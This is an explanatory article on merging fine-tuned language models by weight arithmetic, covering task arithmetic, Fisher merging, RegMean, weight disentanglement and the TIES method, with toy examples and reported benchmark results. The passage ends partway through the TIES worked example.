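# Parameter interference and capability loss when merging fine-tuned language models

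## How models are merged and how a lost skill is measured

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. Usually the networks are copies of one language model, each trained a little further for a particular job, such as mathematics or writing code. The merged model is no larger or slower than any of its sources. Ideally it has all of their skills, but it tends to do worse at each job than the copy trained for that job, sometimes by a little and sometimes so badly that the skill is lost.

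A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Current models have billions of them, mostly in large matrices. Pretraining sets the weights using an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them by continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The base model is the model from which all the copies in a merge started, and a specialist is a copy fine-tuned for one task or domain. A base model may already have been fine-tuned. The five specialists in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine skills, started from a model that had been fine-tuned on 14 million examples.

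Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialist takes up as much storage as the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something cheaper. Their method leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only an update to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The pair of matrices B and A is called a LoRA adapter. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues estimate that storing 100 adapted versions of the largest GPT-3 model takes about 354 GB with adapters, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies.

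The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so one can add it to the weights after training and merge it like any other weight change. Summing two adapters' B matrices and A matrices separately, then multiplying the sums, gives the intended B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ plus the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither training run learned. Stacking the adapters side by side avoids the cross terms but results in a larger rank.

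*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for merging methods, gives mostly practical reasons for merging models instead of training one model on all the pooled data. The data may be private or scattered across teams, and different skills may call for kinds of training that are awkward to run together. Often the specialist models also already exist. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face as of June 2026.

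Merging saves computation only if the specialists already exist. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, spent 4,670 GPU-hours training five specialists from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and then merged them in minutes. Training one model on all five domains together took 3,138 GPU-hours. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that joint training took 58.3% of the computation needed to train specialists and then distill them, which means training one further model to imitate their outputs. Distillation is the main alternative to merging, and DeepSeek used it to combine the specialists behind DeepSeek-V4. Someone who has all the data but no specialists therefore has little reason to merge to save computation.

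### Task vectors and averages

Write θ₀ for the base model's weights, taken as one long list, and θᵢ for those of specialist i. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the difference between them the task vector:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

The simplest way to merge N specialists is the plain average, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

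Task arithmetic instead adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number λ, the merge coefficient, and adds the result to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{TA}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

With one specialist and λ = 1, the merged model is identical to that specialist. For several specialists, Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing candidate values on held-out examples.

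The formulas, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out side by side, look more different than they are, because the base model appears in only one of them. Put λ = 1/N into the second and the base model drops out:

$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i - \theta_0) = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i - \theta_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

The plain average is task arithmetic with a coefficient set by the number of specialists. Other positive coefficients move the merged model along the line that runs from the base model through the average, closer to the base model or further from it. With five specialists, the average corresponds to λ = 0.2, and a merge at λ = 0.6 is three times as far from the base model.

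These merging methods assume that a weight in a given position does the same job in every specialist. The models must therefore share an architecture, so that their positions line up, and they must also share a base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from separate random starts end up with unrelated orderings, so averaging them blends unrelated units. Copies fine-tuned from one base model keep its ordering.

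They also tend to stay close together, which helps. For two models, the loss of the average (loss being the error that training reduces) exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This is a worst case and no forecast. Song and Zheng acknowledge that a complete theory of which capabilities survive a merge is still missing.

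A toy case shows what averaging does to individual weights. Take a model with just four weights and three specialists, A, B and C, whose task vectors, in units of 0.001, are these:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −8 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If the first weight was 0.250 in the base model, it is 0.259 in A and 0.253 in the merged model. A changed this weight a lot and the other two models barely changed it, but averaging divides A's change by three. If A's skill depends on that change, the merge has weakened the skill.

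On the second weight, A and C moved up by 6 and 5 while B moved down by 8, which is a sign conflict. The changes nearly cancel, so the merged weight stays close to its value in the base model, which suits none of the three specialists. On the third weight, all three moved the same way by similar amounts, so the average change of 5 is close to each specialist's own. The small changes to the fourth weight disappear. That may not matter, because some of the changes made by fine-tuning are redundant and can be removed with little effect on the specialist's skill.

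Raising the merge coefficient only partly fixes the problem. At λ = 1, the combined task vector is the plain sum, (9, 3, 15, 0), which fully restores A's change to the first weight. But the third weight moves by 15, two and a half times as far as any specialist moved it, and the change to the second weight still has the wrong sign for B. No single coefficient works for all four weights, which is why later methods treat weights individually. TIES (2023), for example, trims small changes and chooses one sign for each weight.

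The loss that arises when specialists change the same weights in incompatible ways is usually called interference. Papers measure it differently, and the choice of measure matters even in a toy example. Counting sign conflicts alone would flag the first weight as well as the second, because B's −1 opposes A's 9, even though B's −1 is trivial by comparison and C's +1 cancels it.

### Retention and the three yardsticks

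A shifted weight is not yet a lost skill. To find a loss, one has to test the merged model and compare its score with something, and the most common choice is the specialist's score on the same task:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{merged model's score}}{\text{specialist's score}}$$

Ilharco and colleagues used this ratio so that easy and hard tasks would count equally. He and colleagues average it over tasks and call the result "normalized performance". A value of 100% means the merged model performs as well as the specialist, and higher values do occur.

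Retention can be misleading when comparing merges of different specialists. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives the example of weak specialists that score around 60%. They have hardly moved from the base model, so they merge almost without loss, and retention is near 100%. Stronger specialists that score 90% might merge into a model that scores 85%, for a retention of 94.4%. The second merged model is much better despite its lower retention. Retention is therefore a fair way to compare merging methods only when they are applied to the same set of specialists.

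It also gives credit for whatever the base model could do beforehand. The second yardstick, the base model, corrects for this. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) defines the share of the specialist's gain that the merge keeps:

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{\text{merged} - \text{base}}{\text{specialist} - \text{base}}$$

This ratio is unstable when the specialist hardly improved on the base model, because the denominator is then close to zero. Measures that look alike may also define zero differently. The "gap closed" figure in *SimMerge* (2026) sets zero at the score of the other model in the merge, so a negative value means the merged model scored below that model, which is not necessarily the base model.

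The third baseline is a single model trained on all the tasks together. It helps separate the damage done by merging from the difficulty of fitting several skills into one set of weights. If the jointly trained model also loses the skill, merging may not be the cause.

The three can disagree about the same merge. Wu and colleagues trained their five specialists by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks on the answers, and scored all the models on the same tests. The table gives their Qwen3-8B results on competition mathematics (AIME 2026) and on two tests of precise instruction following (IFBench and IFEval).

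| Test | Base model | Specialist | Plain average | Task arithmetic | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 14.6 | 39.9 | 17.5 | 43.3 | 47.2 |
| IFBench | 25.9 | 42.8 | 26.5 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| IFEval | 83.3 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 83.9 |

On IFBench, task arithmetic scores 5.8 points below the specialist, a retention of 86%, which is a failure if the goal is to keep the specialist's skill intact. But it scores 11.1 points above the base model, about two thirds of the specialist's gain, and less than a point below joint training. On AIME, by contrast, the merged model beats the specialist, with a retention of 109%, but trails joint training by 3.9 points.

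On IFEval, the plain average has a retention of 94%, but so would the base model, which has no instruction-following specialist mixed in. The merge kept only one eighth of the specialist's gain. It ties with joint training, but only because the joint model hardly improved on this test either. Wu and colleagues attribute the joint model's shortfall on IFBench partly to its training mixture, in which instruction following had a 19% share. The data mixture therefore affects how demanding a baseline the joint model is.

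Both merge columns show results from adding the same five task vectors, with λ = 0.2 for the average and λ = 0.6 for task arithmetic. Tripling the coefficient raised the AIME score from 17.5 to 43.3, so a skill that seems lost in an average may only be diluted. Larger coefficients also made answers longer. Their mean length grew from 2,042 tokens (word fragments) at λ = 0.3 to 7,334 at λ = 1.0, passing that of the specialists' answers at about λ = 0.5. Some of the merge's lead over the mathematics specialist may therefore come from longer answers rather than a better combination of skills.

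The term "merge collapse", meaning a severe loss after merging, needs the same care. On IFBench, the plain average scored 26.5, which looks like a collapse from the specialist's 42.8 but is still slightly above the base model's score. Merging can also damage abilities that no specialist was meant to change, and for those the natural comparison is the base model. When He and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge specialists of Google's Gemma-2-9b, average retention was 91% on the five trained domains, but the merged model kept only 75% of the base model's performance on unrelated tests such as reading comprehension and translation. Either kind of average can hide the loss of a single skill, as Cai and colleagues warn, so per-task scores are also useful.

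The evidence comparing merging with joint training is less settled. He and colleagues found joint training generally stronger on the trained domains, particularly where the tasks don't conflict and the data are balanced. *To Mix or To Merge* reports a nine-benchmark average of 61.2 for the jointly trained model, 61.0 for the best of six weight merges, and 53.7 for the plain average. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no significant difference between a merge of two specialists and a model trained jointly on the same data (p = 0.66), while both beat the base model. This doesn't show that they are equal, since a benchmark of this size can be too small to detect a modest gap. The comparison also requires the specialists' training data, which people who merge downloaded models often don't have.

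## Averaging and task arithmetic (2021 to 2022)

Weight averaging first became popular as a way to make better use of repeated training runs on a single task. People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, keep the run that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the runs' weights instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, varying the learning rate (the size of each training step), the length of training and other settings.

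The best single run reached 80.38% accuracy, and the plain average of all 72 runs reached 79.97%. Wortsman and colleagues did better with a selective average, the greedy soup. It goes through the runs from highest to lowest held-out accuracy, adding each one only if the averaged model's held-out accuracy doesn't drop. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 runs and reached 81.03%. The gain was larger on five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches, where the greedy soup scored 50.75% and the best run scored 47.83%. With 58 runs of a much bigger image model, the greedy soup set an ImageNet record of 90.94%.

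The evidence from language models was more limited. Wortsman and colleagues ran what they called preliminary experiments, fine-tuning BERT, an early language model from Google, 32 times on each of four text classification tasks. The greedy soup gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two of the tasks and nothing on the other two.

Ensembles give one reason to expect averaging to work. An ensemble runs several models on the same input and averages their outputs. It is often more accurate than any of its members, but running ten models takes ten times as much compute as running one. If a network's outputs changed in proportion to its weights, averaging the weights would give exactly the ensemble's outputs with the compute of a single model. Real networks don't behave this way in general, but for copies fine-tuned at small and moderate learning rates, the soup's accuracy tracked the ensemble's. At high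 learning rates the ensemble was more accurate, and averaging some pairs of runs gave poor results.

### Linear mode connectivity

Earlier work had already shown how badly averaging can fail. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results, W₁ and W₂. The error barrier is the worst error on that line minus the mean error of the endpoints:

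$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big)$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error barrier along the straight line between their weights is about zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed up to two percentage points. The plain average of the weights is the midpoint of that line, so a low barrier guarantees that the average is about as good as the two networks.

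When the copies separated at the random starting point, before any training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. The copies had the same starting weights and training data, so a common start is not enough by itself. Copies that separated a little later stayed connected. Two networks on a small image benchmark needed 1.5% and 3% of the training run before the split, and two ImageNet networks needed 16% and 20%. Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller benchmark with full-length training after the split and got the same result.

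Fine-tuning starts after pretraining ends, well past the point where these networks became stable. Wortsman and colleagues took their idea from a 2020 finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model lie in the same low-error region, or basin. A high learning rate can still move a fine-tuned model out of the basin, which is why the greedy soup needs its check on held-out data.

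These results don't show what happens when the copies are fine-tuned on different tasks. A basin is a region of weights with low error on particular data, so two models can each be in a basin for their own task while the average of their weights performs poorly on both tasks.

### Adding up different tasks

In December 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and then added the task vectors. Merging two of the fine-tuned models kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average. Merging all eight kept 91.2%, while one model trained jointly on the eight tasks reached 99.4% on the same measure. A single network could therefore learn all eight tasks, and most of the loss came from the merging method.

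In "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", the gap between the merged model and the models fine-tuned on single tasks widens as more task vectors are added. This result appears in an appendix that counts only the tasks in the merge. The main chart rises with the number of vectors because it averages over all eight tasks, including those whose vectors are not yet in the merge. Each new vector brings a large gain on its own task, which outweighs the small losses on the others. The best merge often left out some of the available vectors.

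Ilharco and colleagues also downloaded six versions of Google's T5 language model that other people had fine-tuned for tasks such as summarization, question answering and sentiment analysis. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance on average, with more variation than the image pairs, and some merges outperformed the fine-tuned models they combined.

Subtracting a task vector could also reduce an unwanted behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed almost nothing, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its size.

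"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" reports that task vectors from different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), and speculates that this kept interference low when they were added. The least orthogonal pairs came from related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. But random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so this is weak evidence that two skills won't interfere with each other. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning hurt merged models more than they hurt the individual fine-tuned models. Task vectors taken after a few hundred training steps merged about as well as the final ones.

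### Fisher merging

Task arithmetic, which later held up well against newer methods, applies the same coefficient to every weight. A year earlier, *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (Matena and Raffel, 2021) had proposed a more selective approach that gives each model more influence over the weights most important for that model.

Their derivation treats each trained model as evidence about where good weights lie. They place a bell curve around model i's weights θᵢ, which assigns lower probability to values further away. The merged model is the set of weights with the highest combined probability under all the curves. If every curve has the same width in every direction, the merged model is the plain average. Plain averaging therefore assumes that every weight matters equally.

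Matena and Raffel drop that assumption and make the curve narrow for sensitive weights and wide for unimportant ones. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information. For weight j of model i, it is the average squared effect of a tiny change in the weight on the log-probability of the model's own predictions:

$$F_i^{(j)}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_i(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_i(y|x)}{\partial \theta^{(j)}}\right)^2\right]$$

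Here x is an input from the model's training data and y an output drawn from its predictions. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the combined probability is then

$$-\frac12\sum_i c_i\sum_j F_i^{(j)}\left(\theta^{(j)}-\theta_i^{(j)}\right)^2$$

where cᵢ is an optional overall weight for each model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average for each position:

$$\theta^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_i c_i F_i^{(j)}\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i c_i F_i^{(j)}}$$

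In the earlier toy example, specialists A, B and C changed the first weight by 9, −1 and 1, and averaging diluted A's change to 3. Suppose this weight has a Fisher value of 8 in A and 1 in each of the others. Fisher merging then gives (8 × 9 − 1 + 1)/10 = 7.2, which restores most of A's change. It can't do the same for the second weight, where the changes were 6, −8 and 5. If that weight matters most in B, the result moves toward −8 and hurts A and C. If it matters equally in all three, the result is the plain average. Importance weighting reduces dilution but can't resolve conflicts between specialists that need opposite changes, which TIES focused on in 2023.

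The formula also leaves out interactions between weights. A full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store, so Matena and Raffel kept only the diagonal. Estimating the diagonal takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples.

"Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging" first merged five BERT models fine-tuned on the same task, and repeated this for three tasks. Fisher merging beat plain averaging each time and roughly matched an ensemble. When the paper merged models from different tasks, the aim was usually to improve one target task with help from a "donor" model. In one experiment, the target model was fine-tuned on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the donor on a larger test of the same kind. The merged model scored 73.4% on RTE, ahead of plain averaging but behind ordinary fine-tuning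 on the two tasks in sequence. The overall weights cᵢ were chosen for performance on the target task, regardless of how well the merged model did the donor's task. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether one merged model can keep several skills.

Later work suggests that estimating the importance of weights more accurately, as the Fisher information is meant to do, doesn't guarantee a better merge. Many training programs already keep a running average of squared gradients for each weight, which resembles the Fisher diagonal and requires no extra computation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used this average in place of the Fisher values to merge models fine-tuned on eight datasets. It performed considerably better than the Fisher values, although it could do worse when the models had not finished training.

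### RegMean

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, started from what a layer computes. Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix. Write Xᵢ for the inputs that reach such a layer in specialist i, one row per input, and Wᵢ for the specialist's matrix, so that the layer's output is XᵢWᵢ. Their method, RegMean, looks for the single matrix W whose outputs come closest to those of all the specialists, each on its own data:

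$$\min_W\sum_i\lVert X_iW-X_iW_i\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression. Setting the derivative to zero, with Gᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ, gives

$$\sum_i G_i(W-W_i)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W=\Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i G_iW_i$$

The diagonal of Gᵢ measures how strongly each input feature is active in specialist i's data, and the off-diagonal entries show which features are active together. Each specialist therefore has the most influence over the parts of the matrix that its data use heavily. If all the specialists have the same Gᵢ, the formula reduces to the plain average.

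Jin and colleagues run each specialist over some of its training data, record Gᵢ at every linear layer, and solve the equation one layer at a time. They average the remaining weights. The procedure needs no gradients, and whoever merges the models needs the matrices Gᵢ but not the data. The exact formula sometimes produced broken models, so they shrink the off-diagonal entries of Gᵢ, usually by 10%. The solution is optimal only for each layer in isolation. Once the earlier layers have changed, a later layer no longer receives the inputs that RegMean used to fit it.

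Jin and colleagues merged five models trained to recognize emotions in text, each on a different dataset, and six trained to find names in text, each on a different kind of document. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later variants of BERT. The scores are averages over the test sets of the models that were merged.

| | RoBERTa, emotions | T5, emotions | DeBERTa, emotions | RoBERTa, names | DeBERTa, names |
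|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 51.0 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Joint training | 47.8 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble | 27.2 | 38.9 | 28.9 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Plain average | 21.3 | 39.5 | 3.0 | 81.6 | 55.4 |
| Fisher merging | 28.3 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 76.8 | 51.0 |
| RegMean | 38.7 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 |

RegMean was the best merging method in all five comparisons. It kept about 97% of the individual fine-tuned models' scores on recognizing names, but only 73% to 82% on classifying emotions, where joint training lost much less. Fisher merging did worse than plain averaging in three of the five comparisons.

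The base model made a large difference. On emotions, plain averaging kept 80% of the specialists' score with T5 and 6% with DeBERTa. Ensembling the specialists by averaging their outputs often combines one good answer with four poor ones, because they were not all trained on the same task. A merged model therefore has to outperform the ensemble, not just match it.

The emotion specialists also needed a new output layer, which starts from random values. In the table, all the specialists began with the same values. When each began with different values, the plain averages of the RoBERTa and DeBERTa models both scored zero, even though everything below the output layer still came from a common base. RegMean's score fell to 32.6 for RoBERTa and 18.8 for DeBERTa.

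### Weight disentanglement

In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a precise condition for task vectors to combine without interference. Each task vector should change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, Dₜ for the inputs of task t, and αₜ for the coefficient of its task vector. The condition, weight disentanglement, is equivalent to

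$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks}\end{cases}$$

On an image of a traffic sign, the merged model must behave as if it contained only the traffic-sign vector, and on an image from outside all the tasks it must behave like the base model. The comparison gives the traffic-sign vector the same coefficient in the merged model and the single-vector model, which separates interference from dilution. A merge with small coefficients can satisfy the condition perfectly and still perform poorly, because each vector would be too weak even on its own.

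Real models satisfy weight disentanglement only approximately. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often a model with both task vectors added made a different prediction from a model with only the vector for the task being tested. In CLIP, the disagreement was small near the base model and grew once the coefficients scaling the vectors passed 1. This helps explain why the best merge coefficient is usually below 1.

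A common hypothesis at the time was that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so that the outputs respond almost linearly. A linear approximation around the base model has the form

$$f_{\text{lin}}\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_t\alpha_t\,\tau_t^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

In a linear model, the effects of task vectors add without interaction terms, but the second task's vector can still change the output on the first task's inputs. For example, a model's output on a task 1 input might be the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Fine-tuning on task 1 raises the first weight to 1.5, and fine-tuning on task 2 raises the second to 1.5, so the two task vectors are orthogonal. The model fine-tuned on task 1 outputs 1.5, but the merged model outputs 2.25. Linearizing removes the 0.25 that comes from multiplying the two changes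 together, but the merged output is still 2.0 instead of 1.5.

The experiments also contradicted the simple hypothesis. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary task vectors from the smallest of three CLIP models to that model's linear approximation, the average accuracy of the eight-task merge fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the ordinary merge had depended on nonlinear effects. Retention still rose, from 76.5% to 81.9%, because the linearized specialists were less accurate to begin with.

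Training the linearized model from the start worked much better. The eight-task merge then reached 76.5% accuracy and 85.4% retention. For the largest CLIP model, retention rose from 88.8% to 93.5%, though the gain in accuracy was smaller than for the other models. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that the approach can't help with specialists that already exist, because it changes how they are trained.

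The clearest evidence that linearity isn't sufficient came from networks without pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained specialists from a shared random start, which averaged 48.5% on their own tasks. The merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Linearized specialists averaged 27.8%, and their merged model scored 3.8%. The researchers concluded that models acquire disentanglement during pretraining, but left open how.

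This condition is stricter than a useful merge requires, because outputs can change without the answers getting worse. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) replaces it with a weaker condition on loss and gives a necessary and sufficient test for that condition.

The original condition is also hard to apply to language models because it assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. A request to write a program that solves an equation, for example, calls for both coding and mathematics. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, divide up the generated text instead of the inputs. They assume that each specialist differs from the base model only on its own stretch of the answer, and that these stretches don't overlap. Multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities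 by each specialist's ratio to the base then reproduces the relevant specialist's probabilities at every step, because all the other ratios equal 1. Their proof covers combined probabilities, which require running every model, and doesn't extend to merged weights.

*Model Merging* gives some reason to expect approximate linearity after short fine-tuning. It shows that task vectors from short fine-tuning are approximately negative gradients, which point in the direction that reduces the task's loss fastest at the base model. After a single full gradient step of size η, the task vector is exactly −η∇Lᵢ(θ₀), where Lᵢ is the loss on task i, so the sum of the task vectors equals one step of joint training on the summed loss. With more steps, each specialist follows gradients computed at its own updated parameters, and this equality no longer holds.

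Direct tests on language models are still small. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) finds that a linear approximation taken at the base model retains part of the useful signal for models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The base model is still not the best point for the approximation, but the disadvantage is smaller than in CLIP. In a pilot with five adapters for Pythia-410M, a small open language model, a correction based on linearization took about a minute and made a task-arithmetic merge better at predicting the next token of existing text. The forecasts did not identify which freely generated answers would get worse.

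## Sign conflicts, small changes and the TIES method (2023)

Weight disentanglement describes how a successful merge behaves, but it doesn't show which weights cause a merge to fail. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) looked for these weights by comparing task vectors entry by entry. They identified two main sources of interference: sign conflicts, and small changes from some specialists that dilute large changes from others.

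The toy example in the first section has dilution on the first weight (changes of 9, −1 and 1) and a sign conflict on the second (6, −8 and 5). On their conference poster, *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, Yadav and colleagues compare merging to a vote in which models can disagree or abstain. Plain averaging counts every abstention as a vote for no change. Merging more models brings more abstentions and disagreements, which might explain why Ilharco and colleagues saw the gap to single-task models widen with each added task vector.

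### Evidence for the diagnosis

Most of the diagnostic experiments used eleven specialists built on T0-3B, a language model with three billion weights. Their tasks included sentence completion, logical inference and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. Yadav and colleagues trained them with (IA)³, a lightweight fine-tuning method that leaves the base model's weights fixed and learns multipliers for its internal activations. The task vectors in these experiments therefore contain changes to the multipliers, which are far fewer than the model's weights.

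To test for redundant changes, Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest entries of each task vector, set the rest to zero and scored each specialist on its own task. Keeping the largest 20% gave about the same average score as keeping everything, so undoing the other 80% of the changes did little harm.

In a merge, though, a weight that B barely changed may take on a large change from A rather than return to the base model's value, and the trimming test doesn't show that B's skill can tolerate that. A weight may barely change during fine-tuning because the task doesn't depend on it, or because its starting value was already right. The size of the change doesn't distinguish these cases, but Fisher merging can in principle, since it measures how sensitive a model is to each weight.

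Yadav and colleagues then counted sign conflicts. They kept the largest 20% of entries in each vector by magnitude and counted the positions where both positive and negative entries remained. Conflicts occurred even with two specialists and became more common as the number of specialists rose to eleven.

Some of that growth is inevitable. Suppose N specialists each keep a random fifth of their entries, with random signs. A position has no conflict if it has no positive entries or no negative ones, so the share of positions in conflict is

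$$1-2(0.9)^N+(0.8)^N$$

This comes to 2% for two specialists and 46% for eleven. The figure would rise with more specialists by chance alone, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the tasks need opposite changes.

An appendix to the TIES paper reports sign conflicts even between models fine-tuned on the same task, so some conflicts must come from differences between training runs. These can be harmless, since Wortsman and colleagues had averaged models from different runs on a single task without losing accuracy.

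Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tried to measure how much of the disagreement is training noise. They used Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass without generating text. Task vectors from runs that differed only in their random seed had an average cosine of 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was almost the same, 0.41, for runs that used different training recipes to teach different skills.

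They also compared signs with a better baseline than a coin toss. For two vectors whose entries follow bell curves, the cosine c determines how often the signs agree:

$$P(\text{same sign})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

Khan and colleagues subtracted a plain fine-tuned model from each specialist to isolate what its extra training data had added. The shared reference gives all the resulting vectors a common component, so even unrelated ones would be aligned. The formula predicted 65.0% sign agreement on average, and the observed figure was 66.5%. Among entries in the largest 20% of both vectors, agreement was 88%. However, their specialists shared most of their training data, and more distant tasks may produce more conflicts.

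A count of sign conflicts is hard to interpret without a baseline like this one. It also doesn't seem to predict failure well, since *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found little correlation between several measures of weight conflict and severe capability losses after merging.

In the last diagnostic test, Yadav and colleagues used individual specialists rather than merged models. They flipped the sign of each of a specialist's largest entries with some probability, and repeated the test three times. When they did this to the largest 20% or 30% of entries, the average score fell steadily as the probability rose, and the drop became catastrophic. Flipping the signs of the smallest 70% or 80% made little difference.

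Large changes need to have the right sign. But flipping a large entry also moves the model further than flipping a small one, so size explains part of the contrast. A flip also shifts a weight further than averaging usually does. If a specialist raised a weight by 6, cancellation during averaging moves it back toward the base model by up to 6, while a flip moves it by 12, to 6 below its base value.

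The poster makes a stronger claim in its slogan, "Sign is more important than size". *ComPEFT* (2023), a method for compressing task vectors, provides better evidence for this. It keeps the signs of the largest entries, gives them all the same size, and sets the other entries to zero. The shared size is a tuned multiple of the task vector's standard deviation, and tuning that multiple was enough to offset the loss from compression. The exact sizes of the large changes therefore matter little, at least for a single fine-tuned model that hasn't been merged, although size still matters for deciding which entries to keep.

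### Trim, elect, merge

TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". Write τᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for specialist i's change to weight j. The first step keeps the largest k% of the entries in each task vector, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero:

$$\hat\tau_i^{(j)}=\begin{cases}\tau_i^{(j)} & \text{if } |\tau_i^{(j)}| \text{ is in the largest } k\% \text{ of } \tau_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second step chooses one sign for each weight by adding up what is left:

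$$\gamma^{(j)}=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\tau_i^{(j)}\Big)$$

This amounts to comparing the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones. The number of specialists on each side doesn't matter, so one large change can outweigh two small ones.

The third step averages only the changes that have the chosen sign. If A⁽ʲ⁾ is the set of specialists whose trimmed change to weight j has the sign γ⁽ʲ⁾, the merged change is

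$$\tau_{\text{TIES}}^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|A^{(j)}|}\sum_{i\in A^{(j)}}\hat\tau_i^{(j)}$$

Yadav and colleagues call this the disjoint mean. It leaves out the trimmed zeros as well as the changes with the losing sign, so a specialist that made no large change to a weight no longer dilutes the others. Finally, a merge coefficient scales the result, as in task arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{TIES}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,\tau_{\text{TIES}}$$

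Here are the three steps for the toy example, keeping the largest two of the four entries in each task vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trimmed | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, trimmed | 0 | −8 | 5 | 0 |
| C, trimmed | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
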